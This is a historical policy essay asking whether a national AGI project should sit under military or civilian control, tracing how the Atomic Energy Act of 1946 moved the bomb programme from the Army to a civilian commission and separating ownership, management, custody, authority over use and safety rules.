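# Civilian or Military Control of a National AGI Project: What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 Changed and What It Teaches

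## The question and its background

If the United States government builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a national project, should the Department of Defense run the project? No such project exists yet, but several people and one official commission have called for one, and whoever starts it will have to put an agency in charge.

The United States has made a similar choice before. During the Second World War, the US Army built the first atomic bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that many scientists on the project had accepted military control in wartime but thought it unacceptable in peacetime. After a long fight in Congress, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian commission.

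People who think about AGI return to this episode because advocates of a national AGI project already describe it in atomic terms. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It also wanted the secretary of defense to treat the effort as a national priority, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, observed in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that some who ask about a Manhattan Project for AI want faster progress and others want guardrails. Anyone who takes the wartime project as a model also faces the problem that followed it, which was what to do with an Army programme once the war had ended.

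Writers disagree about the comparison. A commentary in The National Interest (2025) treats the atomic energy statutes as a model to learn from, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. It is hard to judge between them without knowing how the Army's project worked, because "military control" describes it only loosely.

### AGI, frontier AI and the host agency

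AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. The 2024 commission had in mind systems that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not they qualify as AGI.

A model of this sort is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights, and for a frontier model it takes data centres full of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips, and anyone with enough of them and a copy of the weights can do it.

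Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build and own today's frontier models. Much of the infrastructure is also private. For example, xAI is building data centres and gigawatt-scale power around Memphis. State ownership remains a proposal, and *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) presents one version of it.

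A national AGI project is a programme in which a government directs, funds or owns the building of AGI, in its own laboratories or through companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the most centralized case, in which the US government has merged all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The host agency is the government body in charge. It could be the defense department, a new commission, or the Department of Energy, which already leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The Hamiltonian Journal points out that the executive order behind the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project.

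### How the Manhattan Project worked

The atomic bomb effort began under civilians. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official Energy Department history, describes how research scientists dominated it until 1942. By then it was part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush himself brought in the Army because the work needed secrecy and enormous factories, which the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build. The proposed 1943 budget allotted the Corps about $54 million for process development, engineering design, materials and sites, and the scientists' committee about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

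The Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. The Corps names its districts after places, and this one took its name from the location of its first headquarters, at 270 Broadway in Manhattan, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). In September Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command of the whole effort.

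Most of the Manhattan Project's work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain the explosive chain reaction. Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs. People mostly associate the project with Los Alamos, which accounted for about 4 percent of the spending. Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for around 80 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*.

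Nearly all the people who did this work were civilians. Wellerstein, using a once-secret personnel report, puts peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. Turnover was high (construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workers every month), so total hires reached roughly 610,000 by the end of 1946. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The Manhattan District's own personnel history gives a peak authorised strength of 699 officers, 6,032 enlisted men and 370 enlisted women. Even if both peaks had fallen in the same month, contractors' employees would have outnumbered soldiers by about seventeen to one. Some of the soldiers were themselves scientists. By the time of Hiroshima the District had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical men, and it used enlisted men to fill gaps in the civilian technical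 staff.

The Army was in command, but it worked through contracts. Universities, chiefly Columbia, Chicago and California, carried out the research. Companies built and ran the factories. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The chemical firm DuPont took on plutonium production.

The choice of a reactor design for Hanford gives a fair idea of how the Army, the scientists and industry worked together. In October 1942 scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory were still weighing several designs. Groves went to Chicago and gave them a week to decide. He left the choice to them but said that a wrong decision was better than none. They settled on a compromise that put a helium-cooled reactor first, and DuPont's engineers agreed. Then new measurements made water cooling look feasible, and the scientists switched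 to it, but DuPont hesitated. In February 1943 Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont reluctantly accepted the laboratory's water-cooled design. The general had set the pace, the university had produced the design, and a company manager had made the engineering choice. The Chicago scientists disliked the arrangement and complained that their laboratory was becoming a subsidiary of DuPont.

Groves also answered to civilians. Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee that oversaw him, and the chemist James Conant, president of Harvard, was Bush's deputy. The other members were a general and an admiral. Roosevelt (1943), in *Roosevelt’s letter to Groves*, wrote that Groves had "immediate supervision" and Bush's committee had "general direction". It is less clear how far the committee restrained Groves. At its most important meeting, in November 1942, it acted on recommendations from Groves and Conant.

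Los Alamos came closest to being a fully military laboratory. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, Groves and Conant (1943) told the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, that it would at first run "on a strictly civilian basis" under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. Its scientists and engineers would become commissioned officers later, no earlier than January 1944. Oppenheimer had already found that the people he wanted objected to this plan. Robert Bacher, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined on the understanding that he would resign as soon as it took effect. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, another Energy Department history, records that it never did.

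Instead, two men shared control of the site. The scientific director ran the research and was responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families. The commanding officer, who reported to Groves, was in charge of the soldiers, the housing and the guards. The guards, though under the commanding officer, enforced whatever secrecy precautions the scientific director thought necessary.

### Five things "control" can mean

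An argument about who should control a project like this can easily run together five separate powers.

Ownership is title to the plant and the materials. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge needed large amounts of copper for its magnet coils, but copper was scarce during the war, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and used that instead. The Army held the silver and Tennessee Eastman ran the machines, but the Treasury still owned the metal.

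Management is the daily running of the work, including hiring, engineering and schedules. DuPont managed the plutonium project at Oak Ridge without owning any of the plant. It insisted on full charge before it would take the job, and Groves gladly agreed. The company worked for its costs plus one dollar because it was still smarting from accusations of profiteering in the First World War. It also offered its patents to the government.

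Custody is physical possession of the finished product. In July 1945, as the Los Alamos team prepared to test the first bomb, Bacher asked Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, to sign a receipt for the plutonium core. Los Alamos was legally a contractor's laboratory, and the University of California wanted a written record that the Army now had the plutonium. The receipt transferred custody to the Army, but the people who had made the core went on assembling the device.

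Authority over use is the right to order that the product be used, and a person can hold it without having physical custody of the product. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, in a memorandum that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the Army was not to drop it on Japan without the President's express authority. The Army kept custody of its bombs but could no longer decide on its own to use them.

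The last of the five is power over safety rules, which one body can write and another enforce. At Chicago, Robert Stone's health division, part of a university laboratory, set emission standards and studied radiation hazards for plants that DuPont would build in Tennessee and Washington. When a rule came from outside the project, the project could end up enforcing it because of secrecy. Outside inspectors could not enter the secret sites to enforce wage and hour law, for example, so District officials investigated their own contractors as agents of the Department of Labor. For some of the most serious safety decisions, it was not settled who had authority. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, started building the world's first reactor under the university's football stands without telling either Groves or the scientists' executive committee. When they found out, Groves and a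 group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that a runaway reaction in the middle of Chicago was very unlikely.

All five powers have counterparts in an AGI project. The plant would be data centres and chips, and the finished product would be the model's weights. An order to use the model might mean releasing it to the public, using it against an enemy's computer networks, or having it design its successor. Safety rules would cover what tests a model must pass and who may stop a training run. A government could own the data centres and let a company manage the training, or it could leave ownership with the company and reserve the decision to deploy for the president. "Civilian control of AGI" could describe either arrangement, as well as several others in which a defense department does most of the work.

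Descriptions of the past are loose in the same way. A commentary in Lawfare contrasts the Manhattan Project, as a classified and military-led effort, with the civilian-led Apollo programme. This is right about who was in command, but it could wrongly suggest that soldiers ran the laboratories or operated the reactors. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, who want the Army to have a part in an AI project, describe the division of work more exactly. They write that the scientists supplied the breakthroughs, while the Army built and secured the places where they worked.

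### A military department under a civilian

The word "civilian" is also ambiguous, because a civilian heads the US defense department. The law bars recently retired officers from serving as secretary unless Congress makes an exception. A civilian, the lawyer Henry Stimson, also headed the War Department, which ran the Army in 1945. If the defense department built AGI, the project would therefore be under civilian control in the constitutional sense, because it would answer to a civilian secretary and an elected president.

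The dispute is more about which institution should run the project than about whether soldiers or civilians staff it. A defense department exists to deter and win wars. That purpose affects whom it hires, what it keeps secret, which congressional committees oversee it, and what its managers count as success. An energy department or a new commission would have different purposes and habits, even if it employed many of the same people.

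A shared purpose can also lead civilians and officers to the same decision. In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee chose to build full-scale plants for three unproven methods of making bomb material, skipping the pilot plants that any manufacturer would normally have built first. Groves, a general, and Conant, a civilian, had both recommended this, and the scientists' executive committee approved. When the first electromagnetic units at Oak Ridge started up at the end of 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut the first unit down. Scientists and soldiers had both accepted that risk because they wanted a bomb before the war ended.

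## The War Department's bill and the revolt against it, autumn 1945

The War Department began planning to give up the atomic project before it had used a bomb. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb and on what to do with atomic energy after the war. On 19 July, three days after the first test, the committee discussed a draft law that would hand the project to a new commission. Brigadier General Kenneth Royall, a lawyer serving in the War Department, and William Marbury, a private attorney the department had consulted, wrote the draft.

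The notes of that meeting (Interim Committee, 1945) are good evidence of what the people behind the bill wanted. All four members present were civilians: Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, and George Harrison, who chaired the meeting in Stimson's absence. Groves, Royall and Marbury came by invitation, along with two lieutenants who were lawyers for the Manhattan District.

Royall and Marbury had proposed a commission of nine, with two seats each for Army and Navy officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall answered that the field was mostly military and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison thought the military board already in the draft would protect the armed forces' interests well enough if the president could also turn the field over to them in a war or a threatened emergency. Groves did not ask for reserved seats but suggested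 that some members should have military experience, though they need not represent the services.

Bush and Conant were also uneasy about what the draft would do to science. Conant thought the commission's powers over research were too sweeping, and wanted a numerical limit below which universities could experiment without endangering national security. Compton suggested basing the limit on the amount of energy released. Bush wanted the bill to require the commission to generally leave basic research to the universities. He also thought the secrecy provisions were too broad, and wanted to allow any publication that did not endanger national security. By October, scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge were making similar complaints in public, while Bush and Conant were defending the bill.

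The committee spent less time on the commission's relationship with its chief executive, the administrator, though it turned out to matter a great deal. Commissioners would receive a daily fee instead of a salary, which the committee hoped would shield them from political pressure. The administrator would earn about $15,000 a year. Groves wanted the administrator to work under general rules, without needing the commission's approval for each decision, much as Groves had run the Manhattan Project. The members also agreed that the commission should be able to exempt some of its spending from detailed accounting, as the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, could. They left the two lieutenants to redraft the bill.

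### What Congress received

Truman sent Congress a message on 3 October 1945 asking for a law on atomic energy. Andrew May, a Democrat from Kentucky, introduced the War Department's bill in the House, and Edwin Johnson, a Democrat from Colorado, introduced it in the Senate. Sources disagree on whether the rest of the government had approved it. Gosling writes that the affected agencies had. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had approved it, which surprised many people.

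Under the bill, nine part-time commissioners would set policy, and a full-time administrator and deputy administrator would run the work. The bill no longer reserved four seats for officers, but officers could still serve on the commission. According to the museum, the two full-time posts were meant for civilians, but officers could fill them in some circumstances, such as a security threat declared by the president. The administrator also had to keep the deputy fully informed. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that this requirement made people suspect a plan to appoint an Army officer as administrator and a Navy officer as deputy. Presumably they thought the clause was meant to let the Navy monitor the Army.

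The commission would have had sole custody of raw materials and deposits, plants and equipment, technical information and patents, and contracts for producing fissionable material (the material that sustains a chain reaction). It would also have made the security regulations, and a physicist who broke them in conversation with a colleague could have gone to prison for years. Accounts of the penalty differ. Gosling gives a maximum of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The museum gives five years and the same fine, while *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives ten years and a $10,000 fine.

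May sent the bill to the House Military Affairs Committee, which he chaired, and scheduled one day of hearings, on 9 October. The bill stalled at once in the Senate. The Congressional Record (1945) shows that Johnson's version, S. 1463, was left on the table the day he introduced it, while most of that day's other bills went to committees. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, then delayed it with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

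### The case for the bill

Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as secretary of war, asked May's committee to hurry. According to the Truman Library, he told the committee that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency and that the War Department wanted to be rid of the responsibility.

Groves, Bush and Conant argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control of atomic energy could prevent its misuse. This is an argument against leaving the field to private companies or individual scientists, but it does not depend on whether the government's managers are military or civilian, and Groves did not claim that it did. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy recorded that, in later Senate testimony, he read out a statement asking for control by "a special commission independent of any existing Government agency".

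Bush sympathised with scientists who wanted to prevent another war, but he also argued that in a world of rival nations every country would try to catch up with the United States. In his view, the United States therefore had to be strong, and it needed a domestic law before it could do much else. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, told the committee that only the military phase of the war was over.

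Bush and Conant supported the bill even though its early draft had troubled them greatly. Some of their objections had succeeded, since the reserved seats were gone. They may also have preferred an imperfect commission to a long delay, during which the Army would go on running the laboratories with no peacetime law. If so, they would have seen passing the bill as the quickest way to end military control, although scientists were attacking it for preserving that control.

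Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the project's most famous physicists, also found the bill acceptable. Oppenheimer had some misgivings, but he gave a good deal of weight to the fact that Bush and Conant, whom he trusted, had overseen the drafting. Fermi's position is harder to pin down because he also worried about government control of research. He said that scientists were not refusing to work for the government, but that they could not do so unless research was free, and that without that freedom the country would lose its scientific lead. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes this remark among the arguments for civilian control. However, Fermi was talking about the freedom to do research, which a civilian commission could also have taken away.

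### The scientists' revolt

Many who had worked under these men disagreed with them. The opposition was strongest at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory and at Oak Ridge. The physicists Edward Condon and Leo Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington, met a group of representatives and asked for more time. May gave them one more day of hearings, on 18 October.

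On that day Szilard and Herbert Anderson, another Chicago physicist, told the committee that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also presented a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists. Its signatories complained that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the president or anyone else for making and enforcing policy. They added that outsiders would find it hard to criticise the commission, because its own security rules could prevent them from learning what it had done.

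The scientists also complained about the bill's purposes. It told the commission to promote the general welfare and the advancement of science, but there was no way to enforce this. They feared that a commission under military influence would go on treating atomic energy mainly as a weapon. Many also hoped for an international agreement on the bomb and thought a secretive, military-looking law would make other countries doubt that the United States wanted such an agreement. TIME reported that Urey favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons.

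The Chicago scientists took legal advice from Edward Levi, a law professor at their university. He told them that the bill amounted to a government judgement about how best to carry out research, and that the government should not be making one. Some scientists went further and objected to nationalising atomic research at all. According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, a few talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

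*The Association of Manhattan District Scientists* describes a manifesto in which members of the project attacked both continued military control and the secrecy penalties. Congress could have changed either one without the other, for example by filling the commission with civilians and keeping every penalty. But the scientists had spent the war under Army security, and most of them probably saw secrecy and Army control as the same thing.

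The scientists had no experience of politics, but they organised quickly. In November groups from the sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office in Washington and one secretary. Supporters also formed the Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, backed the campaign.

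The protests had some effect even on May's committee, which began to overhaul the bill. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945) is the printed record of its two days of hearings. Later that year the committee approved a revised version, H.R. 4566, but some members added minority views to its report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). The revised bill never became law.

By then the bill was also losing support in the White House. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, wrote Truman an analysis of its faults. He thought it did too little for research into peaceful uses and that a good law would draw on scientists' expertise. Truman had asked Congress to pass the bill quickly, but he withdrew his support only weeks later, towards the end of 1945.

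In the Senate, Vandenberg tried to set up a joint committee of both houses and failed. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat who had entered the Senate that year, then persuaded it to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy. He became its chairman and made Condon its scientific adviser. Johnson had a seat on the committee, but his was no longer the main bill. McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December.

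### How military was the bill?

The War Department's bill looks less military than the usual account suggests if one considers the five powers over a project separately. In that account, the Army tried to keep control of atomic energy and the scientists stopped it.

The bill would have transferred ownership of the plants, materials and patents from the Army to the new commission. Patterson had asked for this transfer, and there is little sign that the War Department minded it.

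The critics' strongest objection was to the bill's management structure. Groves wanted a full-time administrator who could make individual decisions without the commissioners' approval, and nine part-time commissioners would have had trouble supervising him. If the administrator had been a general, the Army's methods and many of its people would probably have stayed in place under the new commission. Groves wanted part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would agree to serve. This is plausible, but eminent people with other jobs are also easier for an administrator to manage. Whether the project stayed military would have depended mostly on whom the president appointed, and Congress could not know that in advance.

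Custody of the bombs hardly came up. The bill's list of what the commission would hold covers materials, plants and information but does not mention finished weapons. The scientists' main objections did not concern who could order an attack. Truman had already reserved that decision for himself in August, and even the law that Congress eventually passed did not address it. Wellerstein makes this point in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, part of The President and the Bomb.

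The debate also had little to do with protecting workers and neighbours from accidents and radiation. When people talked about safety in 1945, they mostly meant keeping secrets. Even the limit Conant and Compton wanted for university experiments was intended to protect national security.

The bill provided for civilian ownership and allowed military management, but it was mostly irrelevant to the other three. The scientists were right that officers could have ended up running the commission, though the bill did not require it. Their complaint about accountability seems stronger than their complaint about the Army, because a civilian administrator with the same secrecy powers, the same exemption from detailed accounting and the same part-time supervisors would also have been very hard to check.

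The complaint about the Army was the one that caught on. "Civilian control" was a slogan that a farmers' organisation or a women's club could support without knowing any physics, and it put the War Department on the defensive. It also helped McMahon, a junior senator with a new committee, because he could offer his bill as the civilian alternative to a military one. But the slogan did not address secrecy. TIME's *The Congress* reported that, after five months of argument, McMahon's committee had reduced the problem to whether civilians or the military should guard the secret. The senators all agreed that there was a secret to guard, although scientists kept telling them that there wasn't. The scientists had started out by attacking secrecy, and they were losing on that question while winning on civilian control.

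Historians have mostly told this as a story about military power. Wellerstein writes that the Army helped draft the bill, and that Congress and eventually Truman rejected it for giving the military too much control. He adds that the scientists' movement in particular pushed this argument. He refers readers to the two standard accounts, Alice Kimball Smith's history of the scientists' movement and the US Atomic Energy Commission's *History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. His explanation of why the bill failed could be right even if the bill would not have kept the Army in charge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History more cautiously says that the bill would have given complete control to the government and "possibly the military".

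Power Magazine, a trade publication, suggests a more cynical reading, in which the military was happy to have civilians run a weak institution that kept serving military needs. The bill's part-time commissioners fit this reading fairly well, but its enormous legal powers fit only if one assumes that an officer would have been using them. Nothing in the July notes shows that Groves or Royall had such a plan, though both wanted military experience on the commission, and Royall wanted a good deal of it.

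Truman later agreed with the position Bush and Conant had taken in July. In a letter setting out what he wanted from the law, he wrote that the commission should consist exclusively of civilians. He added that this should not rule out former military personnel, so Groves could have served on it after leaving the Army.

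## From the McMahon bill to the Atomic Energy Act, December 1945 to January 1947

The bill that McMahon introduced on 20 December 1945, S. 1717, gave the protesting scientists most of what they wanted. Full-time civilian commissioners would run atomic energy and hold the bombs as well as the factories. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, quotes two of the bill's clauses on sharing information. One listed "free dissemination of basic scientific information" among the bill's purposes, with "maximum liberality" for related technical information. The other allowed people to share basic science freely. By the time Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, Congress had kept the civilian commission but rewritten the first clause and dropped the second.

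Groves disliked most of what the scientists liked about the bill. According to Gosling, he thought its security provisions weak and its military presence too small, and he wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the weapons.

Truman sided with McMahon. In a letter of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946), he asked for full-time commissioners, preferably only three, because larger groups had proved unwieldy. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material. He wrote that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own these substances. He also asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and for controls on information that would not stifle science, a request that became much harder to grant within two weeks.

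### The Canadian spy case

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring in Canada. The public heard nothing about it until February 1946, while the Senate was working on McMahon's bill. According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), Groves leaked the story to the press. Groves himself was not very worried about the ring, because it was only a Canadian one and he had compartmentalised the work, limiting what each group could learn about the rest. There is only circumstantial evidence that he leaked the story to hurt the bill. The timing fits, and the news helped his argument about weak security.

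Officials used the Canadian espionage case to ask for stronger laws. In press reports from February 1946, reposted as *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*, they complained that the Espionage Act could not stop the flow of information. They were also unhappy that scientists and some committee members wanted to relax compartmentalisation. They said nobody had talked about atomic matters during the war. One officer said the scientists were now like two boys who never stop talking about a car.

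The spy case was a fairly weak argument for military control. The spying had taken place under wartime security, so it could hardly show that a peacetime civilian commission would guard secrets less well. But it did show that the Soviet Union was trying to get atomic information, and it made it harder for senators to defend the phrase "free dissemination". Y-12 attributes the tightening of the bill to growing general suspicion of the Soviet Union. The spy case was probably the most vivid reason for that suspicion, though relations were getting worse anyway.

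### The Vandenberg amendment

McMahon did not dominate his committee. The AIP (American Institute of Physics) lists ten other members, including Vandenberg, the retired admiral Thomas Hart, and Johnson, whose name was on the War Department's bill. The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. TIME reported that by the end the members had tentatively agreed on a bill drafted by McMahon, but the agreement did not hold.

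They still had to settle how the armed forces, which had no seats on the commission, would influence it. In March Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a board of officers alongside the commission. The first version let the board take up any matter it thought affected the common defense and security, which in atomic energy could mean almost anything. McMahon opposed it, and the scientists and their allies organised a wave of protest. Vandenberg then accepted narrower wording that limited the board to "military applications".

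The final law, U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), created a Military Liaison Committee and let the secretaries of war and the navy choose its members and decide how many there would be. The commission had to consult the committee on military applications, including the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, and keep it fully informed about them. In return, the committee had to keep the commission informed of all atomic work in the War and Navy Departments.

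If the committee thought that the commission's action or failure to act would harm the services' responsibilities, it could refer the matter to the two secretaries, but it had no veto. If either secretary agreed, he could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final. Officers therefore had to persuade a civilian cabinet member before their complaint reached the White House.

This was still a large concession. The narrower wording limited the committee to military applications, but the committee itself judged which matters related to them. Officers could learn about nearly everything important the commission did with weapons, and the commissioners knew that a disagreement might go to the president.

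The amendment also seems to have been needed to pass the bill. It gave senators who worried about security a reason to support an all-civilian commission, because the services could protest if the civilians neglected defence. McMahon (1946), in *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946*, reported the bill to the full Senate on 19 April. The Senate passed it on 1 June, unanimously according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Power*, a wire report of the vote, described the measure as an agreed bill with sponsors from both parties and named the officers' right to protest to the president as one of its main provisions.

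### The House tries to add an officer

In the House, McMahon's bill went to the Military Affairs Committee, which May chaired. The committee had spent two days on the War Department's bill, but its hearings on McMahon's ran from 11 to 26 June. May (1946) sent the bill to the full House on 10 July with *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946*.

The House made two changes that mattered for control. It put one military representative on the commission, as TIME reported. It also voted 99 to 94 to remove a provision that would have let the United States share information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries. Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that the provision amounted to promising industrial secrets in advance, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946). The House passed the amended bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

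A conference committee from both chambers then reconciled the two versions. In July, Vandenberg led the senators in refusing the military seat, and the House gave way. This was consistent with his move in March to bring officers into the bill. The liaison committee let the services see the commission's military work and appeal against it, so they had less need of a vote. A single officer on a commission of five could also have been outvoted every time.

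The conference also partly undid the vote on sharing. The final law lists sharing industrial information among its purposes, once there are enforceable safeguards against destructive use. But another section forbids any such exchange until Congress declares by joint resolution that the safeguards exist, so Elston still got most of the practical effect he wanted.

May's conference report, *Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946), is dated 25 July. Both houses approved it the next day, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

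### What the Act provided

The Act opens with a policy statement that makes raising living standards, strengthening free enterprise and promoting world peace subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". In the same statement, Congress acknowledged that it could not predict how atomic energy would affect society and that it would have to revise the law. The United States Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2009) notes that Congress completely revised the Act in 1954.

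**The commission.** The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job. A commissioner earned $15,000 a year and the chairman $17,500. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which gave them some independence. However, the first commissioners' terms all ended two years after the Act became law, and they would need the Senate's consent again to be reappointed. After that, members would serve staggered five-year terms.

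No clause in the Act says that the commissioners must be civilians. The rule comes from older statutes, under which a military officer who took a civil office could lose his commission. Truman had these statutes in mind when he wrote that excluding officers matched American law since 1870. The Act lifts this restriction only for the head of the weapons division. An active officer therefore could not serve as a commissioner and remain an officer, but a former officer could serve.

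The general manager replaced the powerful administrator that the War Department had proposed, and could perform only the functions that the commission assigned. But the president appointed him, and the commissioners could only recommend whom to appoint or dismiss. His salary was $15,000, about what the Interim Committee had planned for its administrator. He worked under five full-time commissioners instead of nine part-time ones.

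**The Division of Military Application.** The AEC had four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application. The director of military application had to be a member of the armed forces. The commissioners chose him, and he kept his rank and military pay, which the AEC topped up to the $14,000 that the other directors earned. So an officer managed the weapons programme from inside the civilian agency but took his orders from the commissioners.

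The General Advisory Committee advised the commission on scientific and technical matters. The president appointed its nine members "from civilian life" for six-year terms, and they elected their own chairman. They had to meet at least four times a year and received $50 for each day of work. Unlike the officers on the liaison committee, they had no right under the Act to appeal if the commission ignored their advice.

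**Ownership.** The AEC owned all fissionable material in the United States, including any that a private laboratory might make. It could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but only in amounts too small for a bomb. The AEC also owned every plant able to make a bomb's worth of material within a reasonable time, though companies could keep operating these plants under contract, as they had for the Army. Unmined uranium ore stayed in private hands, but once it was mined, no one could transfer it without a licence.

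The AEC could research weapons on its own authority. To produce them it needed the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president also decided each year how much fissionable material to make. He could order the AEC to hand weapons or material over to the services for whatever purpose he thought national defence required. This clause, which concerns only custody, let a president return the bombs to the military without a new law. The president could also have the AEC authorise the forces to make atomic weapons themselves.

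**Safety.** The AEC could set standards to protect health and reduce the danger of explosions and other hazards. Contractors had to obey its safety rules and accept frequent inspections. Private users of atomic energy needed a licence, but the AEC did not, because the Act's definition of a "person" excludes it. The AEC wrote the safety rules for its own bomb production, and the Act set up no separate body to inspect its plants.

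Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. Every bill mainly about atomic energy had to go to this committee, which ended the Military Affairs Committee's claim on the subject. The Joint Committee could subpoena witnesses and documents and hire its own experts. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" and report to Congress every January and July.

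This last duty partly answered the complaint of the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists that nobody could check the War Department's commission. But Congress, like the War Department's drafters, let the agency account for some spending on its word alone, although Congress would have to specify those sums in each appropriation.

The table below compares the three texts on the five powers that "control" can mean.

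| Power | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | First McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Commission | Commission | Commission, including all fissionable material |
| Management | Strong administrator under nine part-time commissioners; officers eligible | Full-time civilian commissioners; very small military role | Five full-time commissioners; an officer heads the weapons division; the services can appeal |
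| Custody of weapons | Not listed among the commission's holdings | Commission | Commission, unless the president orders delivery to the armed forces |
| Authority over use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Safety rules | Commission | Commission | Commission, which needs no licence itself |

The biggest change from the War Department's bill was in management. All three texts took ownership away from the Army, and none of them dealt with the decision to use a bomb. Although the Act created a civilian commission, it gave the president at least as much control over the bomb as the AEC. He appointed the commissioners, the general manager and the scientific advisers, set the rate of production, settled the AEC's disputes with the armed services and could move the weapons.

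### Restricted Data

The scientists had attacked the War Department's bill for its secrecy rules as well as for the role it gave generals. The secrecy rules in the law they helped to pass were in some ways harsher.

Congress created a legal class of information called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and its use to generate power, except for data that the AEC decided it could safely publish. Information is ordinarily not secret until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed. The definition applied no matter who produced the data, so a university physicist who had never held a government job would have produced Restricted Data by working out something new about bomb design.

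The penalties depended on what the offender intended:

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| Disclosing it with intent to give a foreign nation an advantage | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| Disclosing it with reason to believe that it would be used for either purpose | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

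The first two penalties also applied to anyone who acquired, stole or destroyed the data with the same intentions. The War Department's bill set a maximum of ten years in prison, even according to the account that gives the harshest penalties.

The Act was much harder on spies than the War Department's bill, but it may have made careless scientists less likely to go to prison. The bill could have punished even a careless remark to a colleague. Under the Act, prosecutors would have had to show at least that the speaker had reason to expect harm to the United States or an advantage for another country, and they could bring a case only at the attorney general's express direction.

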